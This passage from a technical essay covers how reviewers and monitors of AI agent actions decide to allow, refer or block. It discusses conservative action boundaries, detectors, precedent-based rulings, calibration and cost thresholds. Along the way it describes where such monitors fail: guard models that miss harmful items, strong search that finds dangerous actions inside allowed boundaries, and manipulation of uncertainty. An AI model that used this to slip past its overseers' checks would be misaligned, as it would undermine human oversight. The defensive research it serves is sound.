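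A narrow boundary reduces this risk, but Yudkowsky warns that it may still contain some dangerous cases, which a strong enough search could find. Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions inside the boundary is harmful, and the harmful actions also happen to be the fastest. An agent that picks an allowed action at random does harm 0.01% of the time. If it draws *k* allowed actions at random and runs the fastest, the probability of harm is

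$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^k$$

which is about 10% for *k* = 1,000 and 63% for *k* = 10,000. The boundary is the same in each case.

Yudkowsky suggests applying the same caution to the agent's plans. Conservative planning means favoring steps that resemble those in earlier approved plans, so the burrito system would buy ingredients and cook them even if it could build the burrito with nanomachines. In another of his examples, an AI that has seen human players run around in a video game has to get a box to the end of a room, and a conservative plan would keep to the ground even if flying were possible. If every ordinary plan is worse in some important way, the system can propose the unusual one but flag the unusual step for a person to check. In the token example, the agent could fetch private code through the cluster's existing credential service. If there is none, it could prepare the job and ask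 about the upload.

Flagging is also one of Yudkowsky's two replies to the worry about strong search, though he notes that it has the usual problems of relying on users to check things. His other reply is to define conservatism so that a case counts as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with the special property the search was looking for. But any planned event is special in one respect, because the system planned it. Flagging is more practical for now, since a developer can add it without solving this problem.

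### Detectors trained only on safe examples

Two methods from 2026 learn a narrow safe region from data. One, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), uses about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three language models convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The detector compares a new prompt's numbers with those of the most similar harmless prompts and flags the new prompt if the pattern is unusual.

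On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the better version of the detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones, compared with 52% for the best competing system. But on BeaverTails and XSTest, whose harmful requests often read like ordinary questions, both versions wrongly flagged between 78% and 88%. The test design may explain part of the difference. The harmless prompts were instructions to a chat assistant, so a detector that merely recognised tweets would have done well on OffensEval.

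Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, looked instead at a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained two new detectors on about 206,000 harmless examples and compared them with a classifier also trained on harmful ones. On a measure of how well each method ranks harmful examples above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect, the detectors scored roughly 0.04 to 0.08 lower than the classifier on the five larger models. The gap looks larger when each method is allowed to flag 5% of harmless responses. At that threshold, the detectors caught between 26% and 72% of the harmful responses on those models, while the classifier caught at least 90%.

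The detectors also wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text of an unfamiliar kind, depending on the model. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, the rate fell to 4.1% or less. This is a large gain from a few labels, but the adjustment needs some harmful examples after all. The harmless labels also came from the same two new sources as the test, so the problem could return when users bring a third kind of task.

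### Drawing a region around known harms

Enclosing the unsafe examples is also difficult. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic exchanges through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers that reached its final layer, which represents each exchange as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then drew boxes around these points and checked whether the classifier would label everything inside a box as harmful.

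The final layer multiplies each number *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the box runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ in each dimension, the lowest possible sum is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

If even this sum gives a score above the threshold, the whole box is certified. No classifier passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones.

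The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the large box contains every point used to build it, so a single misclassified exchange makes it fail. Kezins and colleagues found such exchanges for all three classifiers. The Llama classifier's lowest score was 0.003, far below its threshold of 0.80. The smaller boxes' failures are harder to interpret, because a failing point cannot be turned back into text, and some points may not correspond to any real prompt.

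Two other findings matter more for the choice between lists. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges in an ordinary test but missed some of the 10,000. A classifier that misses 3% of harmful inputs still has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row. And when the researchers built a single box from 9,900 toxic exchanges, it contained only 23% of the new toxic exchanges as represented in the Llama classifier, even though the new harms were of the same kind. This method also provides no box for kinds of harm that have no examples.

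The researchers also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful points and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would label as harmful. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but it also raised the number of harmless exchanges wrongly flagged on the ordinary test from 6 to 59 out of 100.

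### What a past ruling settles

Neither kind of list distinguishes among the cases it doesn't mention. Courts that follow precedent use a more selective method, which researchers in AI and law have formalised. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two models of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. In one, the result model, a past ruling binds a new case only if every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong for the same outcome. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning (Latin for "with stronger reason").

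S, D and U all count towards "unsafe". Write *F*(*x*) for the set of features that case *x* has, and let *p* be a past case. The model then gives two rules:

- If *p* was unsafe and *F*(*p*) ⊆ *F*(*x*), then *x* is unsafe.
- If *p* was safe and *F*(*x*) ⊆ *F*(*p*), then *x* is safe.

Suppose a person now rules on the token upload, which has S and U. The effect on the other combinations depends on the ruling:

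| Features | After the ruling "unsafe" | After the ruling "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| S alone | open | safe |
| U alone | open | safe |
| D alone | open | open |
| S and D | open | open |
| D and U | open | open |
| S, D and U | unsafe | unsafe, from the earlier label |

If the internal upload is unsafe, posting the token outside the organisation is also unsafe, because the case against it is stronger, though the first labelled example had already settled that. The ruling does not cover an upload that the engineer requested, because the case against it is weaker. A "safe" ruling settles the cases of S alone and U alone, as it did when the candidate rules were counted, but not any case in which material leaves the organisation.

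When cases have many features, one ruling settles few of the possible cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) uses 26 factors, which give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible cases, so a lawyer can almost always find a factor that distinguishes a new case from a precedent. If all 26 factors counted towards "unsafe", a ruling on a case with 13 of them would settle only 8,192 cases, including that one. The remedy is to divide each case into narrower issues and apply precedent to each issue separately. An issue that depends on two factors has only four possible cases, and fewer than 150 precedents could settle every issue. An agent's reviewer could likewise keep separate rulings on whether material is secret, whether the destination is trusted and whether the user gave permission.

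Horty's other model, the reason model, lets each ruling decide more cases by recording the reason for it. If a person rules the token upload unsafe because the material is secret, the ruling also covers S alone, unless a feature favoring safety distinguishes the case. If the recorded reason is that the material is secret and nobody asked, S alone remains undecided. A reviewer that stores only "unsafe" loses this information.

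Both models assume that each feature always counts towards the same outcome. D does not quite fit this assumption. When an agent logs in to GitHub, it sends the engineer's token outside the organisation, but GitHub issued the token and needs it for the login. A reviewer that reasoned a fortiori from the internal upload would block an unrequested login. To prevent this, the developer has to add a feature that counts towards "safe", such as the destination having issued the credential.

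Rulings can also contradict one another. Suppose one person rules the unrequested token upload safe, and another rules it unsafe to copy a public file to the cluster unasked. The second case has only U, so the first ruling implies that it is safe, while the second ruling implies that the token upload is unsafe. Each case would then be both safe and unsafe under the same rules. A program can find such pairs by comparing the features of past rulings, and the developer can send them to whoever sets the policy before the reviewer relies on either ruling.

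## Measuring uncertainty and unfamiliarity

A developer can see exactly which cases are open from a list of candidate rules or past rulings. A trained neural network contains no such list, so the developer has to judge how uncertain the network is from its scores. With two labels, the network computes a single number *z* for each case and converts it into a probability with the same formula as in logistic regression, where *z* was *w*(S + D + U − 1.5).

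A language model acting as a reviewer produces a similar number, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "safe" and "unsafe". The usual measure of confidence is the probability of the more likely label. The simplest way to abstain is to set a threshold, such as 90%, and give no verdict when the confidence falls below it. With that threshold, logistic regression in the token example would abstain on the internal upload when *w* = 4 (88% confidence) but block it when *w* = 8 (98% confidence).

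### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a classifier to withhold a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, it abstains because similar cases carry different labels or because it can't represent the correct boundary between classes. More examples of the same kind may not fix either problem. In novelty rejection, it abstains because little or no training data is similar to the new case.

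A confidence threshold is designed to catch ambiguous cases, but it can fail badly on novel ones. Confidence depends on how far a case is from the dividing line, and a case far from the line can also be far from every training example. Suppose S counted the secrets in the material instead of recording only whether there were any. An engineer asks the agent to back up 100 tokens within the organisation, so S = 100 and the other features are absent. With *w* = 4, *z* is 394 and the classifier's confidence that the backup is unsafe is almost 100%, although no training example contained more than one token.

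The labels can also create false confidence. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) point out that a classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% across the labels it was trained on. If a blurry picture has a 99% chance of showing an aeroplane, a 0.99% chance of showing a cat and a 0.01% chance of showing a dog, even a perfect classifier of cats and dogs would be 99% confident that it shows a cat. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some situations of this kind, no confidence threshold leads to the best possible decision.

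A separate novelty detector can screen cases before they reach the classifier, but it needs a detailed description of each case, such as the text of a command. A detector that received only S, D and U would treat a request to switch off the cluster's logging as familiar, because the request has the same values as the labelled safe example.

### Coverage and selective risk

Selective classification is the formal study of classifiers that can abstain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair: a classifier *h*, which gives the verdicts, and a function *g*, which gives a confidence score. The system returns *h*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) is at least some threshold *τ*, and otherwise abstains. On *N* test cases with correct labels *y*ᵢ, its coverage and selective risk are

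$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}|}{N}$$

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau,\ h(x_i) \ne y_i\}|}{|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}|}$$

Coverage is the share of cases that receive a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold *τ* lowers coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

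Suppose a reviewer judges ten actions with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55. Its verdicts at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55 are wrong. The last column of the table shows what the risk would be if the reviewer ranked all its correct verdicts above its errors.

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
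| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.94 | 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Referring the three least confident cases cuts the risk from 30% to 14%. Referring more raises the risk again, because people take over verdicts that were already correct while the confident error at 0.95 remains. The developer has to refer eight of the ten cases to catch that error. An unfamiliar action can easily cause a confident error like this.

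These formulas count a missed harm and a wrongful block equally. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) uses a more general definition that gives each kind of error its own loss.

### A rule that uses both kinds of doubt

Since confidence and familiarity measure different things, a good rule for abstaining should use both. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best one for a system that meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Let *c*ᵢₙ be the cost of abstaining on a familiar case and *c*ₒᵤₜ the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, with the costs scaled so that a wrong verdict on a familiar case costs 1 − *c*ᵢₙ − *c*ₒᵤₜ. The system should abstain when

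$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term grows as the most likely label becomes less certain. The second contains the density ratio, which compares how common cases like *x* are in unfamiliar data with how common they are in familiar data. If *c*ₒᵤₜ is zero, the second term disappears and the rule becomes a form of Chow's cost rule.

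This example uses *c*ᵢₙ = 0.05 and *c*ₒᵤₜ = 0.15, and takes the classifier's probabilities at face value with *w* = 4. For the token upload, the first term is 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10, so the system should abstain whatever the density ratio is. For the request to switch off logging, the classifier assigns a 99.75% probability that the action is safe, so the first term is 0.002. The system should still abstain if the density ratio is above 0.32. If such commands are twice as common among unfamiliar actions as among familiar ones, the left side is about 0.30, six times the limit of 0.05.

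A developer has to know how unfamiliar cases are distributed to calculate the density ratio, but Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that this information is rarely available. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no learning method can reliably come close to the best rule from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) concludes that the narrower task of detecting unfamiliar data is learnable in some settings, although there may be no method that works in all of them.

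One remedy is to log the cases the system encounters in use. Both groups of researchers show how to estimate the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, so nobody has to sort the log by hand. But the log has to contain the kind of unfamiliar cases that the system will meet later. In Narasimhan and colleagues' tests on images, when the unfamiliar test images came from the same source as those in the mixture, the method that learned from the mixture gave the best results on five of seven datasets. When they came from a different source, simpler methods that used only familiar data often did better.

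The simpler methods can also fail, because they rely on a ready-made unfamiliarity score that may not suit the new data. On pictures of textures, one of them had an average risk across coverage levels of 0.461, compared with 0.350 for a plain confidence threshold. A reviewer of agents faces the same problem, since its log can't contain a kind of harm that no agent has attempted.

### Guarantees from past cases

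Even without knowing these distributions, a developer can use labelled past cases to control the error rate. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of plausible labels. It needs a score for how strange a case looks with a given label, such as one minus the classifier's probability for that label. For a new case, the method tries each label in turn and calculates

$$p(y) = \frac{\text{number of cases at least as strange as the new one with label } y}{\text{total number of cases}}$$

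where both counts include the new case. It keeps every label with *p*(*y*) above a chosen error rate *ε*.

Suppose there are 19 past cases and *ε* is 10%. If labeling the token upload "safe" would make it the strangest of the 20 cases, *p* is 1/20, or 5%, and the method drops that label. If six of the 20 cases are at least as strange as the upload when it is labeled "unsafe", *p* is 30% and that label stays. The set then contains only "unsafe", so the reviewer can give a verdict. *Classification with Reject Option* treats the other two outcomes as abstentions. A set with both labels is an ambiguity rejection, and an empty set is a novelty rejection.

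The correct label is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the distribution of the data. But the error rate among the verdicts, which are the sets with exactly one label, can exceed *ε*. Suppose *ε* is 5% and 1,000 cases produce 50 errors, with 500 sets containing both labels, 480 containing one and 20 containing none. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the empty sets account for 20 errors and the verdicts for the other 30. The error rate among the verdicts, or selective risk, is therefore 30 out of 480, or 6.25%. *Classification with Reject Option* reports that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate.

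The guarantee is also an average over all cases, which is a serious limitation when harm is rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, an error rate of 5% allows 500 errors, which could include all 10 dangerous actions. To test whether the label "unsafe" fits a new case, a developer can instead compare the case only with past unsafe ones. With *ε* at 5%, this requires at least 19 past unsafe cases, because with fewer the method can never rule out "unsafe".

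Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a related guarantee for language models that judge which of two texts is better. The developer chooses a maximum rate *α* at which the judge may disagree with people, and a small probability *δ* that the calibration fails. The method then sets the confidence threshold as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with human labels.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it accepts.
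3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small number of cases.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds *α*.

Stricter targets require many more accepted cases. If the judge agrees with people on all *n* accepted cases, the upper limit is 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*). With *δ* = 10%, a target of 10% requires 22 accepted cases without a disagreement, and a target of 1% requires 230.

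Jung and colleagues found that both the probability a judge model assigned to its answer and the confidence it stated in words were too high. They instead estimated confidence with simulated annotators, giving the judge several different sets of labelled examples and averaging its answers. For GPT-4, this halved the calibration error, the typical difference between confidence and accuracy. They also arranged the judges in a cascade, where a cheap model passes a case to a stronger one whenever the cheap model's confidence is below its threshold.

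On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those verdicts. When the researchers chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement, without the upper limit, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of trials. The cascade abstained more often on cases where people also disagreed with one another. It cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case when it used five simulated annotators, and about a third less when it used one.

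These guarantees depend on the new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This assumption fails if agents change their behaviour after deployment, because the new cases then differ systematically from the old ones. The true error rate can then rise while the calculated rate stays the same.

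The method can still work after a moderate change. Jung and colleagues calibrated the cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it met its target in more than 90% of trials. But both groups came from the same collection and the task was the same, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on an entirely new kind of harmful action.

### Five reasons for a poor curve

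Rabanser and Papernot studied why real selective classifiers do worse than a perfect ranking allows. If a classifier has accuracy *a* when it judges everything, perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 100% at any coverage *c* up to *a*, and *a*/*c* above that. The gap is the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy. In the ten-case example, it is 14 percentage points at 70% coverage. They show that five quantities together limit its size:

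$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

| Source | Example in a safety reviewer | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable noise (Bayes) | The record omits whether the engineer consented | Recording the missing fact, repeated labels |
| A model that is too simple (approx) | The reviewer can only add up features | A more capable model |
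| Poor ranking (rank) | A confident error stands above correct verdicts | A better confidence score |
| Too few test cases (stat) | Fifty cases determine the threshold | More labelled cases |
| Imperfect training or changed conditions (misc) | Agents start to use a new tool | Training for changed conditions, monitoring |

Temperature scaling, a common repair for poor calibration, is of little use here because it doesn't change the ranking term. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, its verdicts at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The ten verdicts above have an average confidence of 82%, but only 70% of them are right. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing *z* by a constant. With two labels, the verdicts stay in the same order, so at any given coverage the reviewer refers exactly the same cases. The new confidences are easier to interpret, but the error originally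 at 0.95 has the same rank as before.

In tests on images, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order in which cases were ranked by confidence. Averaging may not help when all the networks rely on the same shortcut, as in the Waterbirds test. The gap also widened as image quality fell, so abstention became less effective as errors became more likely.

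### Language models' confidence on safety judgements

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether these problems affect language models that judge harmful content. The test used about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing collections. Six general-purpose open models gave a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10, and Hu also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer.

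All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, using constants that ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's constant would lower a confidence of 99.75% to 66%.

Abstention nevertheless helped every model. When the models judged only the half of the items they were most confident about, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo was still wrong on 24.7% of the items it kept. It missed 54% of the harmful items despite having the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, which suggests that good calibration is a poor reason to trust a reviewer.

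The confidence that models stated in words was closer to their actual accuracy, but their internal probabilities ranked errors better for all six. Ranking matters more for referral, but developers can't always use the internal probabilities because some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 mini, do not provide them.

Hu also tested four guard models. They raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's confidence can't be used to judge harms outside its four categories. The tested models are much weaker than today's best, and harmful content is much rarer in ordinary use than in the tests, so the exact error rates will differ in practice.

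In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict was wrong. The language model could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive, for example because a video had no transcript, or that the policy did not settle the case. The second model used these answers as inputs, along with the language model's internal probabilities and stated confidence. A case with missing evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while a policy gap leads to new guidelines or further training.

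The gains were large for short English texts. With GPT-4o mini, the best simple confidence threshold escalated 331 of about 900 cases and cost \$132 in review time and estimated business losses, slightly more than the \$127 cost of trusting every verdict. The second model escalated 148 cases and cut the cost to \$38. For videos in 12 languages, the new method cost less than trusting every verdict with seven of nine language models and more with the other two. These figures assume that a review costs 64% as much as an error. That ratio is far too high for an error that exposes a secret or deletes a database.

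Asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence without improving its calibration, so Bachar and colleagues reported results without it. A model trained to reason may behave differently. In Hu's test, a version of Llama trained this way had a calibration error of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. It flagged fewer harmless items (16.5% compared with 84.8%) but missed more harmful ones (20.8% compared with 7.7%).

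### Unequal abstention

The same abstention threshold can affect groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of AI-assisted decisions in the United Kingdom, reviews earlier studies in which uncertain predictions were concentrated among under-represented groups. Abstention could widen differences in accuracy between groups, and even lower accuracy for the groups that already had the worst results. Accuracy can fall, as in the ten-case example, when a group's remaining errors are confident ones, because referring more of its cases then removes mostly correct verdicts.

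Deferring uncertain cases to a person can also mean treating groups differently. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of consumer credit, where an applicant from a group with sparse credit records is more likely to go to manual review, wait longer and depend on one loan officer's judgment. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They prefer selective friction, which always shows the decision-maker the prediction but adds a warning when it is uncertain. They think this is easier to defend legally, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions, since people often rely too much on a model's recommendation.

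The evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, while an AI agent's reviewer mostly judges commands. A similar pattern is plausible, with agents stopping more often for review if their teams use unusual tools or write in a language that is rare in the training examples. A developer can check by calculating coverage and selective risk separately for each group, provided each has enough labelled cases.

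Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, and someone could create it deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. As part of the defence, it proposes auditing the model's calibration and proving that the audited model is the one in use.

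## Weighing missed harms, wrongful blocks and the cost of review

The probability that an action is unsafe isn't enough to decide what to do with it. A 10% chance of trouble may be acceptable if the worst result is an untidy folder, but not if the action could delete the only copy of a customer database. The decision also depends on three losses. Let *p* be the probability that the action is unsafe, *M* the loss from a missed harm, *B* the loss from a wrongful block and *r* the loss from a review, including the delay. For now, suppose that the developer knows *p*, that reviewers are always right (in practice they aren't), and that an action can only be allowed or blocked, with no option in between.

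### Two thresholds

Allowing the action costs *M* if it is unsafe and nothing if it is safe, so the expected cost is *pM*. Blocking costs *B* only if the action is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Referral costs *r* either way. Allowing is therefore cheaper than referral when *pM* < *r*, and blocking is cheaper than referral when (1 − *p*)*B* < *r*. This gives the rule

$$\text{allow if } p < \frac{r}{M}, \qquad \text{block if } p > 1 - \frac{r}{B}, \qquad \text{refer in between}$$

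There is something in between only if *r*/*M* is less than 1 − *r*/*B*, which is the same as

$$r < \frac{MB}{M+B}$$

If a review costs more than this, the developer should never refer actions for review. It should allow them when *p* is below *B*/(*M* + *B*) and block them when *p* is above it.

Suppose *M* = 100, *B* = 2 and *r* = 1, so that a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block. The limit on *r* is about 1.96, so referral is worthwhile for some actions. The reviewer should allow an action when *p* is below 0.01, block it when *p* is above 0.5, and refer it in between. At *p* = 0.1, for example, allowing costs 10 on average, blocking 1.8 and referral 1. The thresholds move as the costs change:

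| *M* | *B* | *r* | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 2% (no referrals) |

The upper threshold stays at 50% even if a missed harm becomes ten times worse. Blocking and review both prevent the harm, so its size doesn't affect the choice between them. An organisation that becomes more worried about leaks should refer some actions that it used to allow, but it has no reason to block more actions.

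The cases that look most uncertain are also not the ones most worth reviewing. At *p* = 2%, allowing and blocking each have an expected loss of about 1.96, and a review reduces it by nearly 1. A review gains nothing at *p* = 50%, where blocking has an expected loss of only 1. A 90% confidence threshold sends the wrong case to review, because it accepts a "safe" verdict on the 2% case and refers the 50% case.

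The rule minimises average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, compares a sure loss of \$20 with a 1% chance of losing \$1,980. The gamble loses \$19.80 on average, but most people would gladly pay the \$20 to avoid it. If a review cost \$20 and a missed harm cost \$1,980, the rule would allow an action with a 1% chance of harm, since *r*/*M* is slightly above 1%. An organisation that would rather pay for the review can set *M* higher than the direct damage.

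### Chow's rule and the price of a review

Chow's 1970 rule is the special case in which both errors carry the same penalty. In the two-class version that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses, the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The classifier gives a positive verdict if the probability of the positive class is above 1 − *c*, a negative verdict if it is below *c*, and no verdict in between. Setting *M* = *B* = 1 and *r* = *c* in the rule above gives the same thresholds. The limit on *r* becomes one half, the average penalty for guessing at random. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a rejection is worthwhile only if its penalty is lower than that.

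The classifier's decision depends only on which side of a threshold a case is on. With *c* = 0.2, the decision is the same at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96. Similarly, with *M* = 100, *B* = 2 and *r* = 1, the reviewer should block the token upload whether logistic regression gives it an 88% or a 98% chance of being unsafe.

In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), Bao-Gang Hu credits Pietraszek with the version of the rule for errors with unequal costs, and derives a more general rule in which the cost of a rejection can also depend on the true class. This matters for agents because a delay is a loss only if the action was safe. Suppose half the cost of a review is the reviewer's time and the other half is delay. A review then costs 1 for a safe action and 0.5 for an unsafe one. The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper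 one rises from 50% to 67%, so some actions that would otherwise be blocked should go to review.

A developer can often estimate the loss from an error, but Hu points out that the losses from rejection are generally unknown. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) describe a system that checks scientific claims with language models. They assume that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining causes no loss. This ranking justifies requiring more evidence to support a claim than to refute it, but it doesn't determine how often to abstain. With *r* = 0, the thresholds are 0 and 100%, and the system should abstain whenever it is less than certain. Abdaljalil and colleagues instead measured the error rate over a range of confidence thresholds.

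Chow had proposed another solution in 1957, which was to fix the share of rejected cases and minimise the error rate. A developer whose staff can review 50 actions a day could similarly refer the 50 for which review reduces the expected loss most. In effect, this raises *r* until only 50 actions are still worth referring.

Doctors face a similar choice between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating a patient immediately. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds that separate these options from the benefits and risks of the treatment and the reliability and risks of the test. A test is therefore useful only if its result could change the treatment. The same applies to an extra automated check on an agent. Suppose a reviewer estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being unsafe, and a check would lower this estimate to 60% or raise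 it to 95%. If the upper threshold, above which the reviewer should block the action, is 50%, neither result would change the decision, so there is no reason to run the check.

### What the rule gives for the token upload

The candidate rules for the token upload don't determine *p*. If every rule on a list is equally plausible, *p* is the share of rules that classify the upload as unsafe, and the four lists considered earlier give four answers:

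| Rules allowed | *p* | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that fits | 50% | refer or block (equal cost) |
| Each feature can only make an action worse | 72% | block |
| Unsafe when the action has every feature on some list | 43% | refer |
| One feature decides | 67% | block |

The rules need not be equally plausible. On the list of 18, all five rules that classify the upload as safe require material to leave the organisation. Suppose a security officer finds each of these *k* times as plausible as each of the other 13. Then

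$$p = \frac{13}{13 + 5k}$$

With *k* = 3, *p* falls to 46% and the reviewer should refer the upload instead of blocking it. The reviewer should allow it only if *k* exceeds 257. With these costs, an argument about which rules are more plausible can change the choice between blocking and referral, but allowing the upload would require near certainty that the internal cluster is harmless.

Choosing wrongly between blocking and referral also adds little to the expected loss. If *p* is really 72%, an unnecessary referral adds 0.44, and if *p* is really 43%, blocking adds 0.14. Allowing the upload would bring an expected loss of between 43 and 72.

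So far the calculation has treated the upload as a single event. If engineers' agents will attempt the same upload ten times, one review can settle all ten cases for a total cost of 1, while blocking all ten costs 5.6 on average at *p* = 72%, so referral is much better. In general, if one ruling will settle *n* identical cases, the developer can replace *r* with *r*/*n*. With *n* = 10, the thresholds become 0.1% and 95%. This is a strong argument for sending a recurring open case to a person early, provided the later cases are the same.

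### When the probability is only an estimate

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are exact, but a trained classifier only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend Tortorella's method, which sets the thresholds using the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates and the costs. The developer then relies on how often the classifier has been right on labelled cases rather than on its probability estimates.

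Errors in estimating *p* matter most near the lower threshold. If the classifier estimates *p* at 0.5% when it is really 3%, the reviewer allows the action at an average cost of 3, when a review would have cost 1. If the classifier estimates *p* at 60% when it is really 40%, the reviewer blocks the action at an average cost of 1.2, only slightly more than the cost of a review.

The lower threshold is harder to check. Jung and colleagues' method needs 230 error-free cases for a limit of 1%, but about 2,300 if *M* is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.1%.

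### Choosing without a probability

Sometimes nobody has a reasonable basis for estimating *p*. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. A narrow range may be enough for a reviewer to decide. If *p* is between 5% and 40%, referral has the lowest expected loss throughout that range, so a better estimate would not change the decision.

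If even the range is unknown, one option is to give every possibility the same probability. Sunstein regards this principle of insufficient reason as essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think one outcome is more likely doesn't make them equally likely. The result also depends on how the possibilities are divided. For the token upload, giving "safe" and "unsafe" equal weight makes *p* 50%, while giving the 18 rules equal weight makes it 72%.

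Minimax cost, which decision theorists also call maximin when they count benefits instead of costs, ignores probabilities and picks the response with the least bad worst case:

| Response | Cost if unsafe | Cost if safe | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

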